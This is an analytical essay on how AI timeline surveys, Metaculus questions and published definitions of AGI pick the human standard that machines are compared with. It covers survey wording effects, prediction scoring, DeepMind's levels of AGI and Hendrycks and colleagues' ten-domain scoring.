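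The problem is greater when people may use the tools during the test. If a person scores 65 percent alone and can consult a machine that scores 95 percent, they can get 95 by copying every answer. They score lower only if they reject correct answers more often than they catch errors. A machine could then hardly ever score much above "human level", because the human score would rise with its own. Banning the tools avoids this, but the baseline then describes people working without tools that many of them now use in their jobs. Some forecasters avoid part of the difficulty by tying their question to the workforce of a particular year.

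Kurzweil and Kapor anticipated this difficulty in 2002. The rules of their wager define a human as a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, whether through an implant or an external computer. A strict reading might exclude anyone who has learned from a chatbot, so the committee may have trouble finding three judges and three other human players who qualify by 2029.

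## The human standard in forecasts of AI progress

Kurzweil and Kapor had to define "human" in the rules of their wager because a committee will decide who won. Every forecast needs a similar rule so that people can agree on whether the predicted event has happened. "Machines will be intelligent by 2040" is too vague to check, and forecasters have usually tried to make such predictions more precise by comparing machines with people.

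A poll from the early 1970s shows that mentioning humans in a forecasting question is not enough to define the standard. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results. Nearly all the answers were 20 years, 50 years or more than 50, and the median was 50 years, which points to about 2022. That year has passed, but whether the median forecast was right depends on which adults, and which of their abilities, Michie meant.

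### How surveys define the event

Most later definitions refer to paid work. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. To pass it, programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. He proposed only a definition and did not survey anyone.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) used several human standards. They asked participants at a 2009 conference on AGI when a machine would pass a third-grade exam, which American children take at about age nine, when one would pass a Turing test, and when one would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

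Müller and Bostrom returned to jobs as the standard. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these would have linked their questionnaire to particular groups of researchers. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded the expert to answer anyway. They later thought they should have explained "most professions", which could mean most of the professions on a list, many of them rare, or the professions in which most people work.

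AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same abbreviation for a far more demanding event. By the definition quoted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether such machines are feasible, even if nobody uses them. A separate question, about "full automation of labor", applies the same standard to every occupation instead of every task.

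*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gave HLMI a third meaning, under which machines must collectively be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019. The tasks are those in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The question that respondents read included "in 2019", though the body of the paper leaves it out. Specifying the year keeps the comparison group fixed even if workers' abilities later change. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, which limits comparison with its own results.

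The most demanding comparison group appears in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In that survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI had to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

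The table gives the year by which the median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of the event, or the equivalent year from the survey's combined forecast. For AI Impacts, it shows the latest survey, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Reference population | Tasks | Conditions | Respondents | Survey date | Median year |
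|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | People who ordinarily do the jobs | Paid jobs | Acceptable performance | None | None (proposed in 2005) | None |
| Baum and colleagues | Nine-year-old pupils | Third-grade exam | None reported | 21 conference participants | 2009 | 2030 |
| Baum and colleagues | People in general | Turing test | None reported | The same 21 | 2009 | 2040 |
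| Baum and colleagues | Nobel-level researchers | Scientific research | None reported | The same 21 | 2009 | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | No major disruption to science | 170 people from four groups | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Median human paid to do the task in 2019 | Over 90% of O*NET tasks | Machines may share out the tasks | 289 researchers | 2019–20 | 2060 |
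| AI Impacts, tasks | Human workers | Every task | Unaided, better and cheaper, feasible | Part of a sample of 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Human workers | Every occupation | Unaided, better and cheaper, feasible | Another part of the same sample | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 | Experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

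AI Impacts sets the standard as doing "every task better than human workers" but doesn't say whether a machine has to beat the average worker or the best one. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected those two milestones to be several decades apart.

### Comparing one survey with another

Harder definitions do not always come with later dates in the table. AI Impacts required every task and got 2042, while Zhang and colleagues required 90 percent of them and got 2060. The surveys were five years apart, and in that time ChatGPT appeared and researchers' expectations changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from when each survey was run.

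It is also hard to separate from the choice of respondents. Müller and Bostrom put the same question to four groups within about six months, and the median answers differed by up to ten years. The median was 2040 at two conferences on AGI, 2048 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most cited AI authors. The overall median matches that of the AGI conferences largely because they supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, used only the answers from the most cited authors because the other groups consisted of enthusiasts or people chosen without an objective rule.

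Forecasts from different conferences can differ by much more than ten years. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 41 percent of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said that it would take more than fifty years. Three years later, Baum's respondents expected Nobel-level research by 2045. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a demanding standard, but people who attend a conference on AGI are also unusually likely to think that AGI is coming.

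Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects. They asked new respondents about a new definition, and asked people who had answered AI Impacts' question in 2016 the same question again in its original wording. The combined forecast was 2060 for the new definition and 2076 for the older, stricter one. A stricter definition would be expected to give a later date, but the second group gave only 49 usable answers, and in 2016 its members had already forecast a slightly later date than the full sample (2062 against 2058). The sixteen-year difference could be due partly to the wording, partly to the particular people asked and partly to chance.

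Surveys also treat the possibility of "never" differently. Müller and Bostrom left out the 4 percent of respondents who said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues fitted each answer with a curve that rises to 100 percent eventually, even for someone who doubts that the event will ever happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability that most of its members will agree that AGI exists by then was 80 percent. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

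0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 percent. That forecaster's even-odds year is therefore later than 2050, and it is a mistake to set 2050 beside AI Impacts' 2042 as if they were the same kind of number.

The same survey answers can give different dates depending on how they are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers, the date moved from 2061 to 2058. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median is 2040 but the mean is 2081, because some people chose years centuries away and nobody could choose a year in the past.

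### Changing the wording within one survey

Comparing answers within one survey removes the effect of the date and much of the effect of who answered. Baum's respondents expected a machine to do as well as a nine-year-old at school by 2030 and as well as a Nobel laureate at research by 2045. Counted from 2009, the wait is 36 years for the laureate and 21 for the child, or about 70 percent longer, although the tasks differ as well as the humans, since nine-year-olds do not do research. With only 21 respondents, all from a single conference, the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the 15-year gap is larger than the whole range between Müller and Bostrom's four groups.

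Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when a machine would match a typical human in most professions, and then how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that event. The median answer was 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. Among the most cited authors, the median for thirty years was 50 percent. The two questions differ in more than the reference population, because the first requires the machine only to equal people and the second requires it to surpass them greatly. Still, the same people answered both questions, and for many of them the choice between the typical and the best human made a difference of decades.

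The gap between tasks and occupations is the largest wording effect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took nearly all its questions unchanged from earlier years, so the gap can be tracked across surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

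(Portfolio gives 2059 for tasks in 2022.)

The order of the dates is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks of a nurse or a plumber, and it is hard to see why automating those occupations would take another half century. One would expect the two dates to be the same, or the date for occupations to come first, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation. AI Impacts remarked when it released the results of its 2023 survey that the two questions had once again "got very different answers". In the latest survey, according to Portfolio, the researchers call the reason for the 56-year gap unclear and suggest that differences in the definitions and in how the questions are asked may explain part of it.

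The human standard can't explain this difference, because both definitions compare machines with human workers and use the same words, "better and more cheaply". Laws and customers' preference for people can't explain it either, if respondents followed the instructions to think about feasibility and ignore the advantages of being human. Respondents may have pictured different things. "Task" suggests something short and separate, like the items in an AI benchmark, while "all occupations" suggests the hardest job they know, including everything that job descriptions leave out. Different participants answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice the conflict.

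A smaller oddity in the 2023 answers supports the same conclusion. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists an expected wait of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That would be 2050, three years after machines were forecast to be better than people at every task. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because mathematicians had failed at most of these problems too, and a machine can be better than people at mathematics without solving them. But respondents do not seem to have chosen their date for "every task" by estimating when machines would master the hardest ones.

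Dates also change when the event stays exactly the same. Some respondents give the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50, while others give the number of years until the probability reaches 10, 50 or 90 percent. People who answer in the second way expect HLMI sooner. Zhang and colleagues say that their forecasts were 57 percent shorter, but the coefficient behind this figure is −0.570 on a logarithmic scale. Since

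e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

the waits were 57 percent *as long*, or 43 percent shorter. If one group expected to wait 60 years, the other would expect 34. The effect would not survive the strictest statistical correction in that paper, but the 2016 survey had found the same thing. A difference of twenty or thirty years between two forecasts may therefore have nothing to do with which humans, or which tasks, the respondents had in mind.

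### How Metaculus settles its questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and moderators decide the outcomes by criteria they publish in advance. Its questions therefore specify particular tests instead of referring to a "typical human". A survey can leave that phrase undefined because nobody has to decide whether an AI has met that standard.

For the question about the first "weakly general AI", a single unified system has to do four things:

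- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a former chatbot competition
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-admissions test, after training on fewer than ten such exams
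- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder requirements. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. Given suitable robotic hardware, it has to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It also has to solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and score at least 75 percent in every subject of MMLU, with an average of 90 percent.

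On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every office occupation. That is much harder than assembling one model car, the physical task in Metaculus's definition of a general AI system, although leaving out mainly physical jobs would seem to make the institute's definition easier to meet. The 18-year difference has at least two causes, because the definitions differ and the people who choose to forecast on Metaculus are not a panel of experts. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much each cause contributes.

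The criteria make it possible to reach a verdict, but a person who met them all would be unusual. One of the four tests for weakly general AI requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which by definition three in four students don't reach, although Metaculus describes the tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The general system must average 90 percent on MMLU, just above the estimated expert score of 89.8 percent, so a person who matched it would be near the top of dozens of professions at once. Assembling the model car is a challenge for a patient hobbyist. Because a machine has to pass all the tests, the date of "general AI" could depend entirely on when a robot can assemble small plastic parts.

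Moderators still have to use judgement. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, for example, and they have to decide how closely such a test resembles the one in their criteria. They now argue about the details of particular tests rather than the meaning of "human", which is an improvement because the details are on record.

A third Metaculus question, about parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, specifies exactly which humans the machine is compared with. Three expert interviewers design exam questions to favor the humans and put the same questions to a machine and three graduate students over two hours. The students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, attend universities that a recognized list ranks among the top 25 for research. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing who wrote them. The machine succeeds if it outscores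 at least two of the three students.

This is a high standard if "human-level" suggests an ordinary person. One physics graduate of such a university admitted that he was not at all confident of passing. Among the students themselves, the standard is the median. A fourth student of the same ability would be equally likely to finish first, second, third or last, and would pass by finishing first or second, which would happen half the time. A machine only as good as the students would also have an even chance in one exam. If different developers held three separate exams, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent.

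All the participants may use the internet, but they may not consult other people. The internet rule was probably written with search engines in mind. The machine itself is assumed not to be available online, but the question has no rule about other AI systems. A student in 2035 could apparently use the best public model, so the new machine would have to beat a graduate student assisted by that model.

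### Scoring old predictions

The best-known attempt to assess predictions about human-level AI is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 said when AI would arrive. The predictions concerned many kinds of machines, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year for "human-level AI". When a prediction gave a range, he used the midpoint. When it gave a date only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date, because there were about as many predictions of one kind as of the other.

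Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) put the arrival of AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. There was less support for the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictors chose a date within five years of the end of their own life expectancy. Predictions were often fifty years apart, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest.

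Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. This became their most quoted result, but AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error. The column they took to identify experts recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction. Neither the cluster around twenty years nor the similarity with failed predictions depends on that column. However, the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by 2012.

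Those 15 predictions could be called failures, despite the vague standard, because no machine at the time was near human level by anyone's definition. But a vague standard won't be enough to judge predictions once machines are better than some people and worse than others, which is when forecasters would most like to know who was right.

A common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score:

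score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone in 2016 gave human-level AI a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years. The score is 0.49 if it has arrived and 0.09 if it hasn't, so nobody can calculate the score without knowing o.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. The poll is small, and its respondents may not be typical. But experts who share a definition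 would normally argue about the future, and these researchers disagreed about whether AGI already exists.

A vague human standard also makes the average forecast misleading, even before any of the predicted dates arrive. Suppose five respondents imagine a machine that matches the median adult and answer 2030, while five others imagine one that matches professionals and answer 2060. The median answer is 2045, which no respondent gave for either kind of machine.

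The Forecasting Research Institute settles such questions differently, by counting AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it has. This produces a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Someone certain that a machine would meet the definition in 2030 should still give that year a low probability if they expected the other members to take longer to be convinced. These two predictions are easy to confuse. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, the institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had framed a question of this type.

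Armstrong and Sotala thought the lack of feedback was one of the main reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best when they soon learn whether they were right, but they can't check a prediction about 2045 until then. A vague standard makes this worse, because even in 2045 they may not be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

Forecasts about narrower events do provide feedback. Zhang and colleagues asked about milestones that each specified a task and often a group of people to compare with, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, or beating professional game testers at every Atari game. In 2016, researchers gave the Atari milestone an even chance of being reached by late 2033, but a DeepMind program reached it in March 2020, more than a decade earlier. They gave AI an even chance of beating top poker players by the middle of 2021,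 and it did so in July 2019. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022. Two were, so the forecasts were somewhat too optimistic overall, though the difference could be due to chance.

Part of Zhang's definition of HLMI can also be measured. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030. Even 97 percent would fall short of HLMI, because the study counts minimally sufficient work as success, while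 HLMI requires better work than the median paid person's. The study also leaves out the physical tasks in O*NET.

### Whether a rough standard is good enough

Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely define HLMI precisely, so they may have been predicting radically different things. He still thought their answers were somewhat informative, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away and did not. On this view, a survey can show whether researchers expect enormous changes within a lifetime, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the typical human is a graduate.

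AI Impacts' surveys allow a test of this reply, because the question has kept the same wording. If respondents were only naming a comfortable distance, the distance would stay about the same from one survey to the next. In 2016 the even-odds date for every task was 45 years away. It was 37 years away in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Researchers were clearly reacting to something, and the largest change came in the survey after the release of ChatGPT. (The latest figure does fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 16 to 25 years, but the first two were well outside it.)

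Some of the change may come from the sample. The largest fall came in the 2023 survey, when AI Impacts began to invite authors from six publication venues instead of two. The response rate in 2024 was only about 10 percent, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Even so, the date moved five years closer between 2023 and 2024, when both samples came from six venues. Surveys that keep the same question can show that opinion is changing even if their standard is rough.

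The reply is much weaker if it means that the dates themselves are useful. Replacing "task" with "occupation" moved the most recent forecast by 56 years, about three times as much as eight years of remarkable progress in AI had moved it. A government that read only the first answer would prepare for 2042, while one that read only the second could wait decades longer. The effect of the wording isn't constant either, because the gap between the two answers has nearly halved since 2022.

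It is also unclear whether the dates come from any view about how AI will develop. If they did, people who expected the milestones early should also expect HLMI early, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two forecasts. With about three milestones per respondent, they could have missed a weak correlation, but they would probably have found a strong one. Muehlhauser had noticed in conversation that when he persuaded people to change their minds about one of the reasons for their forecast, they rarely changed the forecast. He suspected that the same might be true of his own.

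His review also shows why a single rough standard cannot serve everyone who wants a date. He suggested defining HLMI more precisely as a machine that could do 95 percent of occupations as well as the median person paid to do them, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost of a human worker. A machine that expensive would put almost nobody out of work, so someone interested in unemployment should ask about 70 percent of occupations at the same cost as a human worker. Someone who fears losing control of AI should ask about a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and about matching the 90th-percentile worker at any price. These events could be decades apart, and neither can be dated from a median forecast for "most professions" and a "typical human".

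## The human standard in definitions of artificial general intelligence

Muehlhauser advised forecasters to choose a definition that suits their question. People who talk about AGI seldom say which definition they are using, although published definitions compare machines with people as different as preschool children and top scientists.

The term "artificial general intelligence" started without a clear comparison group. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems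 and learn to solve new ones. It doesn't mention humans, and a system could meet it and still do worse than most adults at most tasks.

### The people whom definitions name

The philosopher David Chalmers defines a machine as having human-level intelligence if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. This assumes a single scale that can measure both machines and people, which is hard to find if a machine is far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at common sense.

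*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives Legg's definition as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The word "typically" limits the tasks, excluding research mathematics because most people can't do it at all. In the wording that Marcus attacked in 2023, "better than typical human performance", the word "typical" also sets how well the machine must do them. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, acknowledge that such definitions don't specify which tasks or which people.

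OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", so the humans are presumably those who do the work now. The charter doesn't specify whether a machine has to outperform the average worker in each job or the best one, or how to measure "most". Suppose office work accounts for 40 percent of working hours but 60 percent of wages. A machine that outperformed every office worker and could do nothing else would meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

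Marcus's 2022 definition requires resourceful and reliable intelligence, and he proposed five tasks to test for it. The machine should understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Only specialists can do the last two, and hardly anyone can do all five.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They mean a single person, and explicitly reject a standard that combines the knowledge and skills of all well-educated people.

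The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets the kind of standard for full AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he argues that there is no single "human level" because people differ too much, and that a machine would be far above people in some abilities and below them in others. He still finds it useful to name several grades. "Human-competitive" AI works at an average human level, "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks as well as an expert, and "full" AGI does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts. Aguirre says that no human has this last kind of intelligence, and asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one. A machine could therefore be an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and far from a full AGI by Aguirre's, even if they all agreed about what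 it can do.

#### Childhood as a scale

An older proposal measures machines against children. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted to draw a road map for the field but had no agreed starting point, so they followed human mental development from birth to adulthood. One axis of their map shows the four stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget described:

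- From birth to about two, infants acquire perceptual and motor skills, such as grasping and searching for hidden objects.
- From two to six, children form memories, mental images and language, but can't yet coordinate them logically.
- From six to adolescence, they learn to reason about classes and numbers.
- From adolescence, they can use deductive logic and think about hypothetical events.

Adams and colleagues placed test scenarios along these stages, including a virtual preschool, a grade-school reading curriculum and a high-school classroom. In another scenario, based on a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. They thought that most ten-year-olds could do this reliably with a little experience. They used Nilsson's standard, the ability to do most paid jobs, as the endpoint.

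Age is a convenient scale because children tend to acquire abilities in a similar order. Psychologists have used it since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test that compared each child with others of the same age. But machines need not follow that order. In the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, GPT-5 got full marks for calculus, which put it ahead of most adolescents, but none for recalling a story from the day before, which put it behind preschool children. Adams and colleagues partly anticipated this and did not order the underlying abilities, because researchers taking different approaches to AI were already pursuing them in different orders.

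### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to rate systems on a set of levels instead of asking whether each one is an AGI. They drew six principles from nine earlier formulations of AGI. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and should require both breadth and a high standard of performance. It should cover cognitive tasks but not physical ones, and count potential rather than actual use. The test tasks should be ones that people value outside the laboratory. The definition should also mark stages of progress toward AGI rather than a single endpoint.

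Their scheme rates a system as narrow or general and assigns it a level of performance. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online tasks through Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
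| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

(Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso".)

"Skilled adults" are those who have the skill that a task requires. To rate a system's written English, for example, testers would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The reference population therefore changes from task to task, and this makes the same level much harder to reach on some tasks than on others when everyone is counted. If a share s of all adults has the skill, and all of them outperform everyone without it, a machine at the q-th percentile of skilled adults has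 this percentile among all adults:

100 − s(100 − q)

If one adult in ten can program, a machine that matches the median programmer programs better than 95 percent of adults. At a skill that everyone has, such as recognising faces, a machine that matches the median is better than only 50 percent of adults. Both machines would be rated "Competent" at their skill. A machine at the 40th percentile of programmers would still be rated "Emerging", although it programs better than 94 percent of adults.

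This is a sensible way to compare a machine with the people whose work it might do, but the result depends on who counts as skilled. "Adults who can program" might include anyone who once took a course, or only professionals, whose median ability is much higher. Morris and colleagues don't specify where to draw the line, and they don't always follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their definition requires it to outperform 90 percent of people who can draw.

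To qualify for a level as a general system, a machine must reach that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100 percent, since individual people's abilities are also uneven. Almost no one would meet a requirement of at least median performance on every task. But they also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. If they mean that literally, a few failures would disqualify a system that had passed nearly everything else.

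They do not supply a benchmark, and they think any good one would have to keep adding tasks. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools. They suggest that it may be more informative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because such drivers are the alternative on the road.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), in 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality based on the range of tasks an AI agent has mastered. The criticism is fair, because Morris and colleagues use five grades above zero for performance but only two for breadth, which is what distinguishes AGI from other AI.

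The scheme's main use is to show how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues place the definitions of Legg and Shanahan at Level 2 and OpenAI's at Level 4. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss so many topics, and Morris and colleagues place this view at Level 1. Two people could agree that a system is at Level 2 and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, but they would know that their disagreement was about the meaning of the term.

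### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to score AI systems as a percentage. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Marcus. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over more than a century by finding which tests the same people tend to do well or badly on. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

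| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
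| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction time, quick comparisons | 3 | 3 |
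| Total | | 27 | 57 |

(Fourati cites the total for GPT-5 as 58 percent, although the ten scores add up to 57.)

Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. Speed has ten tests worth one point each, from reading a passage to drawing circles with a mouse. Long-term memory storage gives four points for associations and three each for stories and exact recall. The definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions. Anyone may grade a system using the best tests available, and others can judge whether the grades are reasonable.

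GPT-5's score of 57 percent is its share of the available points, not the percentage of people it outperformed, and only 100 percent counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent corresponds to a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension, and that by "well-educated" they don't mean having a college degree. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus integral. Many graduates could answer one of these, but far fewer could answer all three. The median graduate would therefore probably score below 100 percent, so the standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

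*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims that AGI has arrived, treats the definition more favorably, rating it highly for specifying its reference population precisely. It finds the definition ambiguous on one point, whether a system may count as an AGI if it shows its abilities only when prompted. Burnell and colleagues, however, cite the framework among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

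#### Weights and workarounds

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. Like Fourati, Reynolds worries that points from other domains can hide a complete failure to store memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They say that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the scores for all ten domains alongside the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts together.

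But the choice of weights affects only a system's measured distance from AGI. Suppose memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally. GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44 percent, but a system would still need full marks in every domain to reach 100. The amnesiac system that worries Reynolds would therefore not qualify as an AGI under either set of weights. The definition is instead too strict, because requiring success in every domain excludes most people too.

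Researchers also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Many AI systems make up for poor long-term memory by rereading very long records, and for unreliable recall by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create a brittle illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. A system that keeps good notes could therefore do well on memory in Burnell's framework and badly in Hendrycks's. People keep notes too, but a person who couldn't remember yesterday's conversation without them would have a serious impairment.

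### Human samples in the 2026 proposals

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. Three of them, Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the levels of AGI, which compared machines with skilled adults, a group that varied with the task. The new framework instead compares machines with one representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

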